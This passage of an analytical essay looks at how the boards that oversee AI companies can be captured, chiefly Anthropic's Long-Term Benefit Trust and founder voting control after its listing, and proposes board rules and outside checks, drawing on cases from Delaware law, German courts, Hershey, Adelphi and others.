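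In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the company board within four years. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, followed Kreps and Hastings onto the board in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April. The announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention who had elected him, but loops infers that the trust did, since other stockholders had filled the remaining seats.

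If that is right, four directors elected by the trust were in office from April 14. Kreps resigned on May 22, so the trust's full majority lasted just over five weeks. Her seat was still empty in early October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders: the chief executive Dario Amodei, the president Daniela Amodei, and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

The charter then in force gave the chief executive a casting vote, which he could use only if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. That vote made the empty seat a much greater disadvantage for the trust. The table assumes that each group votes together and everyone attends.

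| Company board | Can the trust's directors pass a motion the others oppose? | Can they block a motion the others support? |
|---|---|---|
| All four trust seats filled | Yes, by 4 to 3 | Yes |
| One trust seat empty, no casting vote | No, the vote is tied | Yes |
| One trust seat empty, chief executive breaks ties | No | No |

With the seat empty and the casting vote in place, the trust's directors could not even block a proposal unless one of the other three directors voted with them. The trust itself was also short two members from August to October 2026, so its check on the company was weakest in the months before the listing.

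loops was describing the charter before the listing and expected Anthropic to amend it again just before the offering closed. The October rule is therefore weak evidence about the chief executive's powers since then. A casting vote matters only when an even number of directors vote, so filling the fourth trust seat would remove most of its importance whether or not the new charter kept it. It could still decide a meeting that one of the trust's directors missed.

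The trustees elect the director for that seat, so they could have solved the problem themselves. A careful search for someone qualified and free of conflicts can take months, and Kreps's successor would have joined a company about to go public. But the trust gave up its majority while the search continued, and the chief executive would have had the advantage in any disagreement. The trustees could have kept the majority by electing a temporary director while they looked for a permanent one.

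### The founders' single share

The seven co-founders hold the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority decides how to cast its votes, so any four can control 50.1% of the general vote, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, Founder LLC casts its votes in the same proportions as the Class A stockholders.

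That number falls as founders leave. If four or five remain, three can direct the vote, and if three remain, two can. The share lapses only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Just before it lapses, two people, possibly the Amodei siblings, could control most of the general vote.

New stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%, and they have other votes too. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of about 17 billion. The founders therefore own roughly a tenth of the company. If they all voted alike, their share of the general vote would be at least

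0.501 + (0.499 × 0.10) ≈ 0.55.

The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the total includes Class N shares that have no vote.

The founders' control no longer depends on keeping their wealth in Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. But at the debut price, each founder's 240 million shares were worth nearly $27 billion, and the 20% outside the pledge was worth more than $5 billion. The trustees have no financial stake, so they have less to lose when judging a safety decision that threatens the share price.

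Outside investors also lost their own seat through the listing. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it set up a separate seat for investors so that the company board would always include someone they had chosen. Razavi held that seat in October 2026. After the listing, the founders' votes decide who fills all three board seats that the trust does not fill, so an investor can sit on the board only with the founders' support.

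### Nominations and the employees' vote

The trust's control of most board seats makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. KSL reports that such a company does not need an independent nominating committee, and that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its committee. Nominating committees usually find and vet board candidates, so the trust's control has made it easier for a manager to influence who joins the board that supervises her.

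Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which lets them vote on a few matters that Popular AI describes as specified protections. Before the prospectus appeared, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

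The employees' vote therefore gives the trust some protection from the founders, but how much depends on whether staff would oppose the people who run their company. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all of them sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees might behave differently, especially if the founders were abandoning a safety promise. But they would own shares, and they would probably hear the founders' account long before the trustees'.

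Daniela Amodei's place on the nominating committee would matter more if the committee could put the trust's choices to an employee vote, because she, a founder, would then help decide which of those choices the staff could overturn.

### Amending or ending the trust

When Anthropic designed the trust in 2023, it expected the trustees to agree on most changes with either the company board or the other stockholders. But it also allowed "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic gave no figure for these supermajorities, but said they would rise as the trust elected more directors, because by then the stakes would be higher and there would be less need to experiment.

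Three trustees acting together could exploit the cooperative route by giving the trust's consent themselves and choosing the directors who give the company board's consent. If nothing else limited this route, they could lengthen their own terms or make themselves harder to remove. Requiring stockholders or a court to approve changes that benefit sitting trustees would close this gap.

The founders' share has changed who can use the other route. If the supermajority is a share of the general vote, Class A stockholders can never reach it alone, because together they hold only 49.9%. The founders could block any attempt. They could also lead one, and if the required share is s, they would need

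(s − 0.501) / 0.499

of the Class A votes to succeed. The table assumes that everyone votes.

| Required share of the general vote | Share of Class A votes the founders need |
|---|---|
| Two thirds | 33% |
| Three quarters | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |
| 90% | 80% |

The founders' own Class A shares would supply at least ten percentage points of the required vote. With a two-thirds threshold, they would need less than a quarter of the company's Class A votes from other people. With a 90% threshold, they would need the support of nearly all the large investment funds. The exact threshold therefore greatly affects how easily the founders could overrule the trust, but not whether investors could do so against the founders' wishes.

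This changes if each class votes separately. Under the charter that loops examined in October 2026, stockholders could turn the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. Because loops found no way there for other stockholders to override the trust, loops concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement. If a similar class-by-class rule governed that agreement, the founders and the public would each have a veto, and the trust would be safer from both. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties, which suggests that no group can easily do it alone.

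### The dispute over whether the trust is powerless

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything Anthropic's stockholders disliked, and that outsiders had no reason to rely on the trust until Anthropic did. Anthropic had presented the trust as a reason to believe that the company would put safety and shared benefits ahead of profit. But stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and Anthropic had not published the details. Stein-Perlman did not claim to know that the trust was powerless.

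This was a strong argument in 2024. A power is worth little if others can cancel it whenever someone uses it, and the rules that determined how hard it was to cancel were unpublished. The trustees might also have avoided a fight they expected to lose, in which case stockholders would have influenced them without calling a vote.

Anthropic had already defended the override as part of an experiment. Nobody had tested such a trust, and a mistake in its design could have become permanent if only the trustees could correct it. "We are empiricists and want to see how it works," the company wrote, adding that it was not ready to recommend the trust as a model for others. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed the trust, make similarly limited claims, presenting it as a way to fine-tune the public benefit corporation rather than replace ordinary company law.

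The experiment is a good reason to have an override, but not to keep its terms secret. Anthropic could have published the threshold in 2023 and still been free to correct the design. Its promise that the threshold would rise over time meant little to outsiders who did not know the starting level.

The 2026 filings answered part of Stein-Perlman's argument. The trust now has a clear right to elect and remove most of the company board, and ordinary investors cannot outvote the founders to abolish it. On Mowshowitz's reading, though, the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust. In 2024, the main worry was that investors would cancel the trust to protect their profits. Since the listing, the main question has been whether the trust could resist the people who created it.

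The filings also cannot show whether the trustees would use their power. The trustees' public record consists mostly of appointing directors and one another. If they dismissed a director over a safety decision and the dismissal stood, that would be much better evidence than any document.

### Managers, founders and investors

Managers can influence the trust without changing any rules, through their advice on new trustees, the information they supply about the company's models, and job offers like Cuéllar's. Such influence would be hard for outsiders to see.

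The founders are the greater danger for now, partly because they include the top managers. Dario Amodei runs the company, Daniela Amodei chairs its board, and the two need only two more founders to direct the Class F votes. If the trust leaves one of its seats on the company board empty, the directors the founders chose can match its remaining three. If the employees agree, the founders may be able to overrule the trust altogether.

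The founders created a body that can outvote them on the company board, and they have promised to give away most of their shares. They may well be more committed to the mission than any replacement would be. But the trust is supposed to protect the public even if the founders change their minds or make a serious mistake. Capture by the founders would also be hard to recognise, because they have defined what the mission means in practice since the company began.

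Investors have the least formal power while the founders' share lasts. Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting stock, and public stockholders cannot win a general vote against the founders. Investors can still apply pressure, as Microsoft did at OpenAI without a board seat. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. With commitments that large, Anthropic cannot easily afford a long pause, no matter who elects its directors.

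Investors would become more powerful once the founders' share lapsed. Class A stockholders would then elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. They could also reach a supermajority without the founders, so the unpublished 2023 threshold would matter again if it still applied. Anthropic has planned for some of this by having the company board become staggered at that point, which would slow any investor who wanted to replace the directors. KSL adds that directors would still have to follow provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose even if the Class T share ended up with someone who did not support the company's mission.

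The staggered terms could slow the trust down too. It could still replace all four of its directors at once if it kept the right to remove them at any time. Otherwise it would have to wait for their three-year terms to end, and replacing them all would take three annual elections if their seats were spread across all three groups of directors. Delaware's default rule for staggered boards allows removal only for cause, so before the last founders left, the trust would need a charter that clearly preserved its right to remove directors without cause.

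## Rules inside the board that make capture harder

A charter can also protect an overseeing board from its own majority. Members who still trust one another can adopt stricter rules on size, quorum, vacancies and removal before a faction can exploit looser ones.

| Rule | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of seats | Adding seats for allies or abolishing an opponent's seat | Leaving seats empty | The board cannot add an expert it needs |
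| Quorum and votes counted on all authorised seats | Decisions by two people while others are absent | Anything a full majority wants | Absences and vacancies can stop the board from acting |
| Deadline for filling seats | Waiting for an opponent to leave | The majority's choice of candidate | Rushed searches |
| Supermajority appointment | A thin majority choosing only allies | Empty seats | Deadlock |
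| Long, staggered, single terms | Pressure over renewal and sudden turnover | Gradual replacement by allies | Weak members stay for years |
| Removal only for cause and by supermajority | Dismissing opponents for disagreeing | Pressure to resign | A few friends can protect a member who should go |
| Cap on members who also sit on the company board | Directors judging themselves | Informal influence by managers | The board knows less about the company |
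| Supermajority for changing the rules | Repealing the other safeguards | A faction that grows large enough | Mistakes are hard to correct |

### Counting every seat

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives advice on bodies that AI companies set up to promote ethical behaviour. Most ethics boards cannot force a company to do anything, whereas an overseeing board can replace the company's directors. Both kinds of board have to decide whether a majority means most of the members or most of those present. Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, counts only the members present.

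A five-seat board would be safer if every decision needed three votes in favour, however many members attended, because two people could then never act for the whole board. Delaware corporations can adopt this rule in their charter or bylaws, and it causes little difficulty while the board is full. When two seats are empty, the three remaining members must all agree, which gives them a good reason to fill the seats.

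Schuett and colleagues warn that a very high quorum or required majority can bias a board towards inaction. When an overseeing board doesn't act, the company can usually carry on with its plans. They also advise against making emergency meetings depend on a request from the company. Notice periods limit surprise votes. Meta's Oversight Board normally gives at least eight weeks' notice of in-person meetings and two days' notice of remote ones.

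### A supermajority that does not protect the minority

A two-thirds vote requirement for filling vacancies may not protect the minority on a small board. Suppose a five-seat board is split three to two, and one of the two leaves. Two thirds of the four remaining members is 2.67, so the three allies can fill the seat alone. They would need the remaining opponent's vote only if the rule required two thirds of all five authorised seats, which rounds up to four votes.

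| Votes required to fill the seat | Number of votes | Can the three allies fill it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the four members in office | 3 | Yes |
| Two thirds of the four members in office | 3 | Yes |
| Three quarters of the four members in office | 3 | Yes |
| Majority of the five authorised seats | 3 | Yes |
| Two thirds of the five authorised seats | 4 | No |

If an appointment requires four votes, the opponent can reject an ally of the majority. But the seat may then stay empty, and the three may not mind, because they now win ordinary votes three to one instead of three to two. If anyone else leaves, only three members remain, and the board can never fill a seat again, even if they all agree. Anthropic's trust had only three trustees for more than a year, and a strict four-vote rule would have left it unable to appoint anyone.

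The deadlock favours the other side if departing members stay until the board agrees on a successor. Spain's General Council of the Judiciary, which appoints senior judges, had this problem. International IDEA's *Agreement reached to renew judicial service commission, ending five-year stalemate* (2024) reports that parliament needed a three-fifths majority to replace the council's 20 members and could not reach one for more than five years after their terms expired. The old members kept serving, so the delay benefited the conservative Popular Party. According to Nordot, conservatives had held a majority on the council since the party was in government, and the party tried to keep that majority after it lost power in 2018.

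### A fallback appointer

A deadline alone does not solve the problem, because the board may miss it, so the rules also need to specify who then fills the seat. For example, the board could have three months to choose a new member by four votes, after which someone outside the board would choose. The three allies could no longer keep the seat empty, nor could the opponent hold out for a favourite candidate. Both sides would have a reason to settle on someone acceptable before the deadline.

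The two-faction model gives a rough idea of how much this could help. Suppose the factions never agree and the outside appointer is equally likely to choose either side's candidate. A faction then needs all five seats to reach lock-in. Four are no longer enough, because if one of its members leaves, the other three cannot choose the successor alone.

Let T₃ and T₄ be the average number of departures before lock-in when the larger faction holds three and four seats respectively. From three seats, it gains a fourth with probability 1/5, and otherwise the board stays split three to two, in one direction or the other. From four seats, it gains the fifth with probability 1/5, drops to three with probability 2/5, and otherwise stays at four. So

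T₃ = 1 + (1/5)T₄ + (4/5)T₃

T₄ = 1 + (2/5)T₃ + (2/5)T₄

which gives T₃ = 20. Lock-in takes 20 departures on average, compared with 2.5 when a simple majority fills seats. If members stay for ten years on average, that is 40 years instead of five. The probability that the initial majority is the side that locks in also falls, from 0.70 to 0.55.

These figures depend on a neutral appointer. One who always sided with the initial majority would make its control permanent from the start.

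In December 2024, Germany introduced a fallback for electing judges to its Federal Constitutional Court. Each chamber of parliament elects half of the 16 judges by a two-thirds majority. If one chamber has not elected a successor within three months of receiving a nomination from the court, the other chamber may do so, according to Hamenstädt's *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court*. The first chamber can still elect the successor after the deadline.

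In July 2025, the Bundestag, Germany's lower chamber, called off a vote on new judges after conservative members objected to one candidate, Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, reported that the choice would pass to the Bundesrat, the upper chamber, if the Bundestag had not made it by October. The Social Democrats then proposed another judge, Sigrid Emmenegger (DW), and the Bundestag completed the election in September. The deadline may have helped, though the governing parties also had political reasons to end the dispute.

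Under the German fallback, both chambers need a two-thirds majority, so a party with more than a third of the votes in each could block both. An overseeing board should avoid this weakness by letting an outside appointer act without the consent of the people who caused the deadlock.

### Protecting members from their colleagues

Schuett and colleagues recommend that a board remove a member only for a special reason, such as breaking its code of conduct, and only by a special majority. A member's substantive decisions should never be grounds for removal.

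The number of votes needed to remove a member is hard to set on a five-seat board. Suppose the board is split three to two, and the three accuse one of the two of misconduct. If the accused cannot vote, the others are split three to one. Requiring three votes lets the majority remove the accused without the fourth member's agreement, while requiring four lets that member protect a guilty ally.

A larger board can compromise between protecting its minority and removing guilty members. On a nine-seat board split five to four, the eight people judging a member of the smaller side are split five to three. If removal takes six votes, the majority must persuade at least one opponent, and a guilty member needs three allies to stay. Most ethics boards have between 10 and 20 members, according to Schuett and colleagues, who add that conflicts of interest can have an outsized effect on smaller boards.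 However, companies may struggle to find enough qualified people for a larger board.

A removal rule also needs to be in the right document. The National Law Review (2017) describes *Frechter v. Zier*, in which a Delaware judge struck down a Nutrisystem bylaw that required two thirds of the voting stock to remove a director, because Delaware law gives that power to a simple majority. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Frechter v. Zier* (2017), the opinion also gives guidance on which supermajority rules have to be in the charter. A Delaware nonprofit would be wise to put its removal rule in its charter, because section 141 of the Delaware Code lets a nonstock corporation's charter depart from the usual rules.

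Long single terms also protect members. Germany's constitutional judges serve for up to twelve years and cannot be re-elected, so they gain nothing by pleasing whoever would decide on a second term. But members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms and can be reappointed twice, so they may face two decisions on whether they stay. If five trustees each served one ten-year term, with one term ending every two years, a faction would normally have to wait two years between openings.

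Fixed terms let departing members help choose their successors, which can help a group with a thin majority keep it. The board can prevent this by barring departing members from that vote. A harder problem is that expertise in AI ages quickly, and someone chosen for their knowledge of current models might be badly out of date after five years. Research on whether staggered boards benefit ordinary companies has produced mixed results, so it offers little help in choosing how long terms should be.

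### Members who sit on both boards

The OpenAI Foundation could cap the number of its directors who also sit on the company's board, instead of requiring that at least two do not. With a cap of one third, for example, company directors could hold three of the Foundation's current 11 seats, rather than the nine allowed now.

Recusal, in which members with a conflict of interest do not vote, is a less disruptive alternative. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, would require it whenever a decision affects the founding organisation's financial position. But if all nine shared directors at OpenAI recused themselves from a decision to replace the company's directors, only two people would be left to vote, far below a majority quorum. Recusal would therefore work only after the board had reduced the overlap.

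The same proposal would reserve a minority of seats for outsiders with no financial interest and reduce the founding organisation's share of seats over time. Nobody has yet put these safeguards into practice. A minority of outsiders could not win a vote on their own, but they could block appointments if the board also required a supermajority to appoint new members. Under a four-of-five rule, one outsider could stop the board from appointing a friend of the chief executive if one other member also refused to vote for the candidate.

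Separate members will know less about the company, so Schuett and colleagues suggest that they could attend meetings of research teams or the company board, much as Kolter and Christiano do at OpenAI. They also warn that a company can influence a board by funding it directly. Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust that it funds several years in advance. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the people who check an AI company are neither paid by it nor answerable to it.

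A formal committee may satisfy an assessor without being hard to capture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 90% for having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety, and found that most developers had nothing comparable. Yet OpenAI's agreement with California does not limit when the Foundation's board may replace the members of its Safety and Security Committee.

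### Why the rules need one another

A faction will look for gaps in the board's rules, and a supermajority rule for appointments can fail if a simple majority can add seats. Suppose a charter requires four of five votes to fill "a vacancy" but lets a simple majority set the number of seats. Section 223, which Counsel Stack reproduces, refers separately to vacancies and newly created seats. Three members could add two seats, argue that the four-vote rule does not cover them, and fill both under the default rule. The faction would then lead five to two and have enough votes to fill ordinary vacancies too.

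Removal at will undoes staggered terms in the same way, since even a ten-year term doesn't protect a director whom three colleagues can remove at any time. In *Roven v. Cotter*, a 1988 Delaware case, the company Citadel had 13 directors in three staggered classes, which normally means stockholders need cause to remove a director. The court held that stockholders could amend the charter to abolish the classes, ending the protection that depended on them, and then remove a director without cause.

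The power to amend is therefore the most important one to restrict. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, a majority of all the members of a nonprofit's governing body can normally amend its charter, so three of five could change a board size fixed there. But when a charter requires a larger vote than the law does, only that larger vote can change the requirement. If the charter required four of five votes for appointments, changing that rule would also take four votes. Three members could still change the board size unless that clause had its own supermajority rule.

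### Rules that survive a vote on themselves

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative has enough support among voters to replace it. California's requirement that school bond measures win two thirds of the vote was not self-stable, because a simple majority could change it. In 2000, voters lowered the threshold to 55%, with 53.4% in favor.

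In Barberà and Jackson's model, members do not yet know which proposals they will support when they choose how many votes a proposal needs to pass. They know only how likely each member is to favour change. Members who are more likely to favour change generally want a lower threshold.

Sometimes no voting threshold lasts if the same threshold applies to changing it. Suppose that on a five-member board, three members prefer a threshold of two votes, one prefers three, and one prefers four. If the threshold is four, the four members who want a lower one can reduce it to three. The three who prefer two can then reduce it to two. The other two members can then raise it back to three, since two votes are now enough, and the threshold could keep alternating between two and three indefinitely.

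A board can make its voting rule stable by requiring more votes to change the rule than to make ordinary decisions. Barberà and Jackson prove that simple majority for ordinary decisions, combined with unanimity for changing that rule, is always self-stable, meaning that no alternative rule would get enough votes to replace it. When the number of members is odd, the votes of all but one are enough of a requirement for changing the rule. A five-seat board would therefore need three votes for ordinary decisions and four to change the voting rule. On average, members get the outcome they want most often under majority rule, so any other threshold would leave at least one of them worse off and with a reason to object.

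The two-thirds rule for amendments does not always work. In an example with 16 members, 11 want to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions below a majority, which is just enough to reach two thirds. Two thirds means four votes on a five-seat board, which meets the guarantee, but only five votes on a seven-seat board, where the guarantee requires six.

The proof assumes that the voters stay the same, but the members of a self-perpetuating board change over time. Three allies who lack the votes to change a rule today could appoint a fourth and change it next year. Filling a seat should therefore take at least as many votes as amending the rules.

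### The danger of protecting the wrong board

These rules all protect whoever is in office. If a faction already holds four of five seats, a four-vote rule lets it appoint, dismiss and amend, and would stop three members who later wanted to undo the damage. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who studied Ben & Jerry's, told Gioino that designers of such a body have to "imagine successors who are not as congenial" as its current members.

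These rules therefore prevent capture if they are adopted before it happens, but preserve it if they are adopted afterward. German legislators acted while they still had the votes. A constitutional amendment needs two thirds in both chambers, and Hamenstädt notes that no force hostile to the court's independence yet held the third needed to block one. On December 19, 2024, two months before an election, 600 of the Bundestag's 733 members voted for the reform. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *It must not be possible for the rule of law* (2024) explains that the reform wrote the number of judges and their terms into the constitution. Previously, a simple majority could have changed both. The journalist Maximilian Steinbeis had imagined a government using that power to create a new panel of judges to hear every case against it.

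But the legislators left the two-thirds rule for electing judges in ordinary law, where a simple majority can still repeal it. Putting it in the constitution was also risky, because mainstream parties that later lost their two-thirds majority might have been unable to elect judges or remove the rule.

A board should ideally adopt its safeguards before its first members take office, or at least while no faction has a majority. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about stock exchanges, which set the conditions for halting trading while markets are calm so that nobody has to decide during a panic. They also argue that a power to stop something is unproven until someone has used or tested it. A board could test its fallback appointer by asking it each year for a shortlist of people it would appoint.

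Making board members harder to remove would protect a good board from the next pressure campaign, but it would also keep a captured board in place. That makes it harder to advise a board whose independence is already in dispute, such as the OpenAI Foundation's, which critics say is too close to Altman.

Some safeguards carry much less of this risk. Counting votes on all authorised seats, setting a deadline with a neutral fallback, and limiting the number of company directors would restrain a captured board as well as a healthy one, so there is little reason to delay them. Protection against removal, long terms and restrictions on amendment are more dangerous, so there needs to be some way to undo them.

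Anthropic's original design limited the trustees' power to amend the arrangement. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees would need only the consent of the company's directors until the trust gained the power to elect most of those directors, after which they would need the stockholders' consent. If the current documents keep this limit, three trustees cannot rewrite the trust with only the consent of directors they chose.

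*Organizational Lifespan as Commitment* (2026), a study of charitable foundations, suggests that a fixed end date can make sense when later leaders care more about keeping an organisation alive than about its original mission. A board's rules could also expire. Protection against removal, for example, could lapse after ten years unless someone outside the board renewed it. The board could not be trusted with this decision, because a captured board would renew its own protection, and a faction of three could block renewal and wait for the protection to lapse.

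## Outside checks: courts, appointing bodies, staff, founders and investors

Once a faction controls a self-perpetuating board, most of the board's rules favour that faction. Only outsiders, such as a public official, a court, the staff or the investors, can then correct the board. But all of them have interests that could pull the board away from its mission, and some are people the board is supposed to restrain.

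### Who can take a board to court

A state attorney general can investigate a charity's board for misconduct, ask a court to remove directors or undo a transaction, and use the threat of a lawsuit to negotiate changes. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where the Foundation is incorporated, and California, where it has significant operations. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, conclude that the attorneys general could apparently intervene if the Foundation appointed company directors who acted against the mission, or failed to remove them. That is an unusually direct check on the Foundation's board, whose main power is appointing and removing those directors.

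The same paper gives reasons to doubt that the officials would use this power effectively. They may lack the will, the means or the political support, and if they do nothing, hardly anyone else can act. Both attorneys general are elected, so they have some reason to avoid a fight with a company that brings jobs and tax revenue to their states. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made a stock market listing difficult, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. A future attorney general could grant such a request.

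Shareholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit and mission only if they hold enough stock. In a private company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that $2 million in shares is enough once a company is listed. Anthropic's listing therefore gave many more people the right to sue. At the debut price, 2% of the company was worth about $38 billion, while $2 million bought about 18,000 shares.

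They would probably lose. Fried and Reiter explain that a court will uphold a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and made a choice that a person of sound judgement might approve. Directors who fail that test still owe no damages unless they had a conflict of interest.

A jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. According to *AI Governance*, a post by the investment firm Variant, the case failed because Musk sued too late, so no court has yet ruled on whether the mission binds the company.

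Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may be outside the attorneys general's supervision. They oversee charities, but Fried and Reiter classify the trust as a noncharitable purpose trust, which Delaware allows under a separate statute. Its purposes include the stockholders' financial interests as well as the public benefit. The company and certain groups of stockholders can enforce it, but a faction that had captured the trust would also choose most of the directors who decide whether the company sues. The stockholders could still act, but they have much less reason to do so against trustees who have stopped objecting to profitable risks than against trustees who are too cautious.

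Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a Delaware institution as its administrative trustee, but Morley and colleagues describe that trustee's powers as narrow and intended to keep the trust under Delaware law. A better safeguard would be an enforcer who owns no shares in Anthropic, has a right to see the trustees' records, and can afford to go to court.

### Adelphi: removing a whole board

New York's Board of Regents, whose members the state legislature elects, has more power over universities than most charity regulators have over charities. It can remove a university's trustees for misconduct or neglect of duty. In 1995 a group of professors, students and alumni asked the Regents to remove the trustees of Adelphi University, a private university on Long Island. The trustees were paying the president, Peter Diamandopoulos, more than half a million dollars a year.

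In February 1997, after months of hearings, the Regents removed 18 of the 19 trustees, including Diamandopoulos. They found that the board had neglected its duty in setting the president's pay and that two trustees had conflicts of interest because their firms did business with the university. The Regents then appointed new trustees, who soon dismissed Diamandopoulos.

At Adelphi, the same body could remove the board and appoint a new one. This avoided the problem at Ben & Jerry's, where the departure of every independent director left nobody with a clear right to choose replacements. The Adelphi petitioners had their own quarrel with the president, but they had to prove their claims to people who did not share it. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, won in 2023 by threatening to leave, and WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal only after he was back in charge.

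The process still took more than a year, and it depended on evidence such as salaries and contracts. A board that had stopped objecting to dangerous AI models might leave no comparable records. A body like the Regents also creates a new target, since a company that could not influence the trustees might try to influence the legislators who choose its members.

### Hershey: when the supervisor has an election to win

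The Hershey Trust, a charitable trust with self-perpetuating trustees, controls the chocolate maker Hershey and uses its income to support a school for children in need. In July 2002 news emerged that the trustees planned to sell the company so that the school's wealth would depend less on one stock. Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30.

Many people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale and won a preliminary injunction in September. The trustees then abandoned the plan, and the shares fell to $65.

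The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff measured the damage in a 2008 event study, which compares a share's movement after news with the movement expected from the wider market's performance. They found that the shares gained over 25% more than expected when the sale became public and lost nearly 12% more than expected when the trustees cancelled it. They estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth, including about $850 million belonging to the trust.

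These figures support the claim that Fisher protected the town at the expense of the children the trust was meant to help. They do not measure what the town would have lost, because a share price leaves out what workers lose when a factory closes. Some of the jump may also have come from savings a particular buyer expected, which would make it weaker evidence of how badly the trustees had governed. Even so, Fisher had a strong electoral reason to defend the town when his duty was to the charity.

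Attorneys general later dealt with complaints about the trustees themselves. The attorney general's office negotiated reforms in 2013, but they were plainly not enough. After disputes over pay, spending and conflicts of interest, the trust reached a settlement with the office in July 2016. Several long-serving trustees agreed to leave, and the trust accepted a ten-year limit on service, but the remaining trustees still chose new ones.

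Fried and Reiter regard Hershey as an easy case for supervision, because the trust is meant to make money for the school and the company's other investors want profits too. If supervision could go this wrong when the goal can be measured in dollars, it will be harder at OpenAI, where an attorney general would have to judge whether a board had served humanity.

### Letting outsiders choose the members

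An outside appointer can prevent a faction from choosing its own successors. The Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company protects the independence of journalism at Thomson Reuters, the news and information company. It holds a single share that can outvote all the others if someone tries to take control of Thomson Reuters. A committee nominates its directors, who are known as trustees. That committee has included judges from the European Court of Human Rights and representatives of press associations, as well as existing trustees and members of the Thomson Reuters board.

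No faction of trustees could easily win over all these nominators, who have different employers and little financial interest in the result. Still, when the Thomson family's company bought Reuters in 2008, the trustees waived the principle meant to keep Reuters out of any single owner's hands. They argued that Reuters' financial future had to come first. They may have been right, but even well-chosen trustees can give up the rule they exist to protect when doing so seems necessary for the company.

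Outside nominators can also come under pressure, as Lincoln University did before it gave up its majority of nominations at the Barnes Foundation. A lottery makes this harder, because nobody knows in advance whom to pressure. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, uses a lottery to select the committee that chooses its leaders.

The IETF randomly selects the ten voting members of the committee that chooses its leaders. It first publishes a numbered list of volunteers who have taken part in its recent work and announces which future public numbers, such as state lottery results, will decide the draw. Once those numbers are out, anyone can put them through a published formula and check that it produces the same ten members. No more than two can come from the same employer. The committee then interviews candidates for the leadership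 posts, and another body has to confirm its choices.

A panel like this could fill vacancies on an overseeing board. The table gives the probability that a faction wins a majority on a randomly drawn panel, assuming a large pool and no limit on how many members can come from one employer.

| Panel size | Faction is 30% of the pool | Faction is 60% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
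| 15 | 0.05 | 0.79 |

Drawing a larger panel by lottery protects against a faction with few supporters in the pool, but it helps a faction that has a majority there. An AI company would therefore do best to influence who qualifies for the pool. This is a serious risk because the field of AI safety is small, and many of its experts have worked for the leading companies, own their shares or receive their grants. The lottery could exclude people with recent financial ties to these companies, but it would then lose some of the people who understand the models best.

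### Going around a guardian

In 2007 Rupert Murdoch's News Corp agreed to buy Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal. To reassure the family that controlled Dow Jones, News Corp accepted a self-perpetuating, five-member special committee to protect the paper's editorial independence. News Corp needed the committee's approval to appoint or dismiss the top editors.

In April 2008, four months after the purchase closed, the paper's managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure. The committee learned of this only after he had agreed to go. It objected to how News Corp had treated it, and soon approved the company's choice of successor, Robert Thomson.

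News Corp could get around the committee's power over dismissals by negotiating a resignation, so it did not need to capture the committee. A better rule would have required the committee to speak privately with the editor and then approve any departure, including a voluntary one. But the committee also could have rejected Thomson and chose not to. Members who cannot be dismissed may still prefer to avoid a fight with the owner.

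### Should investors be able to overrule the guardians?

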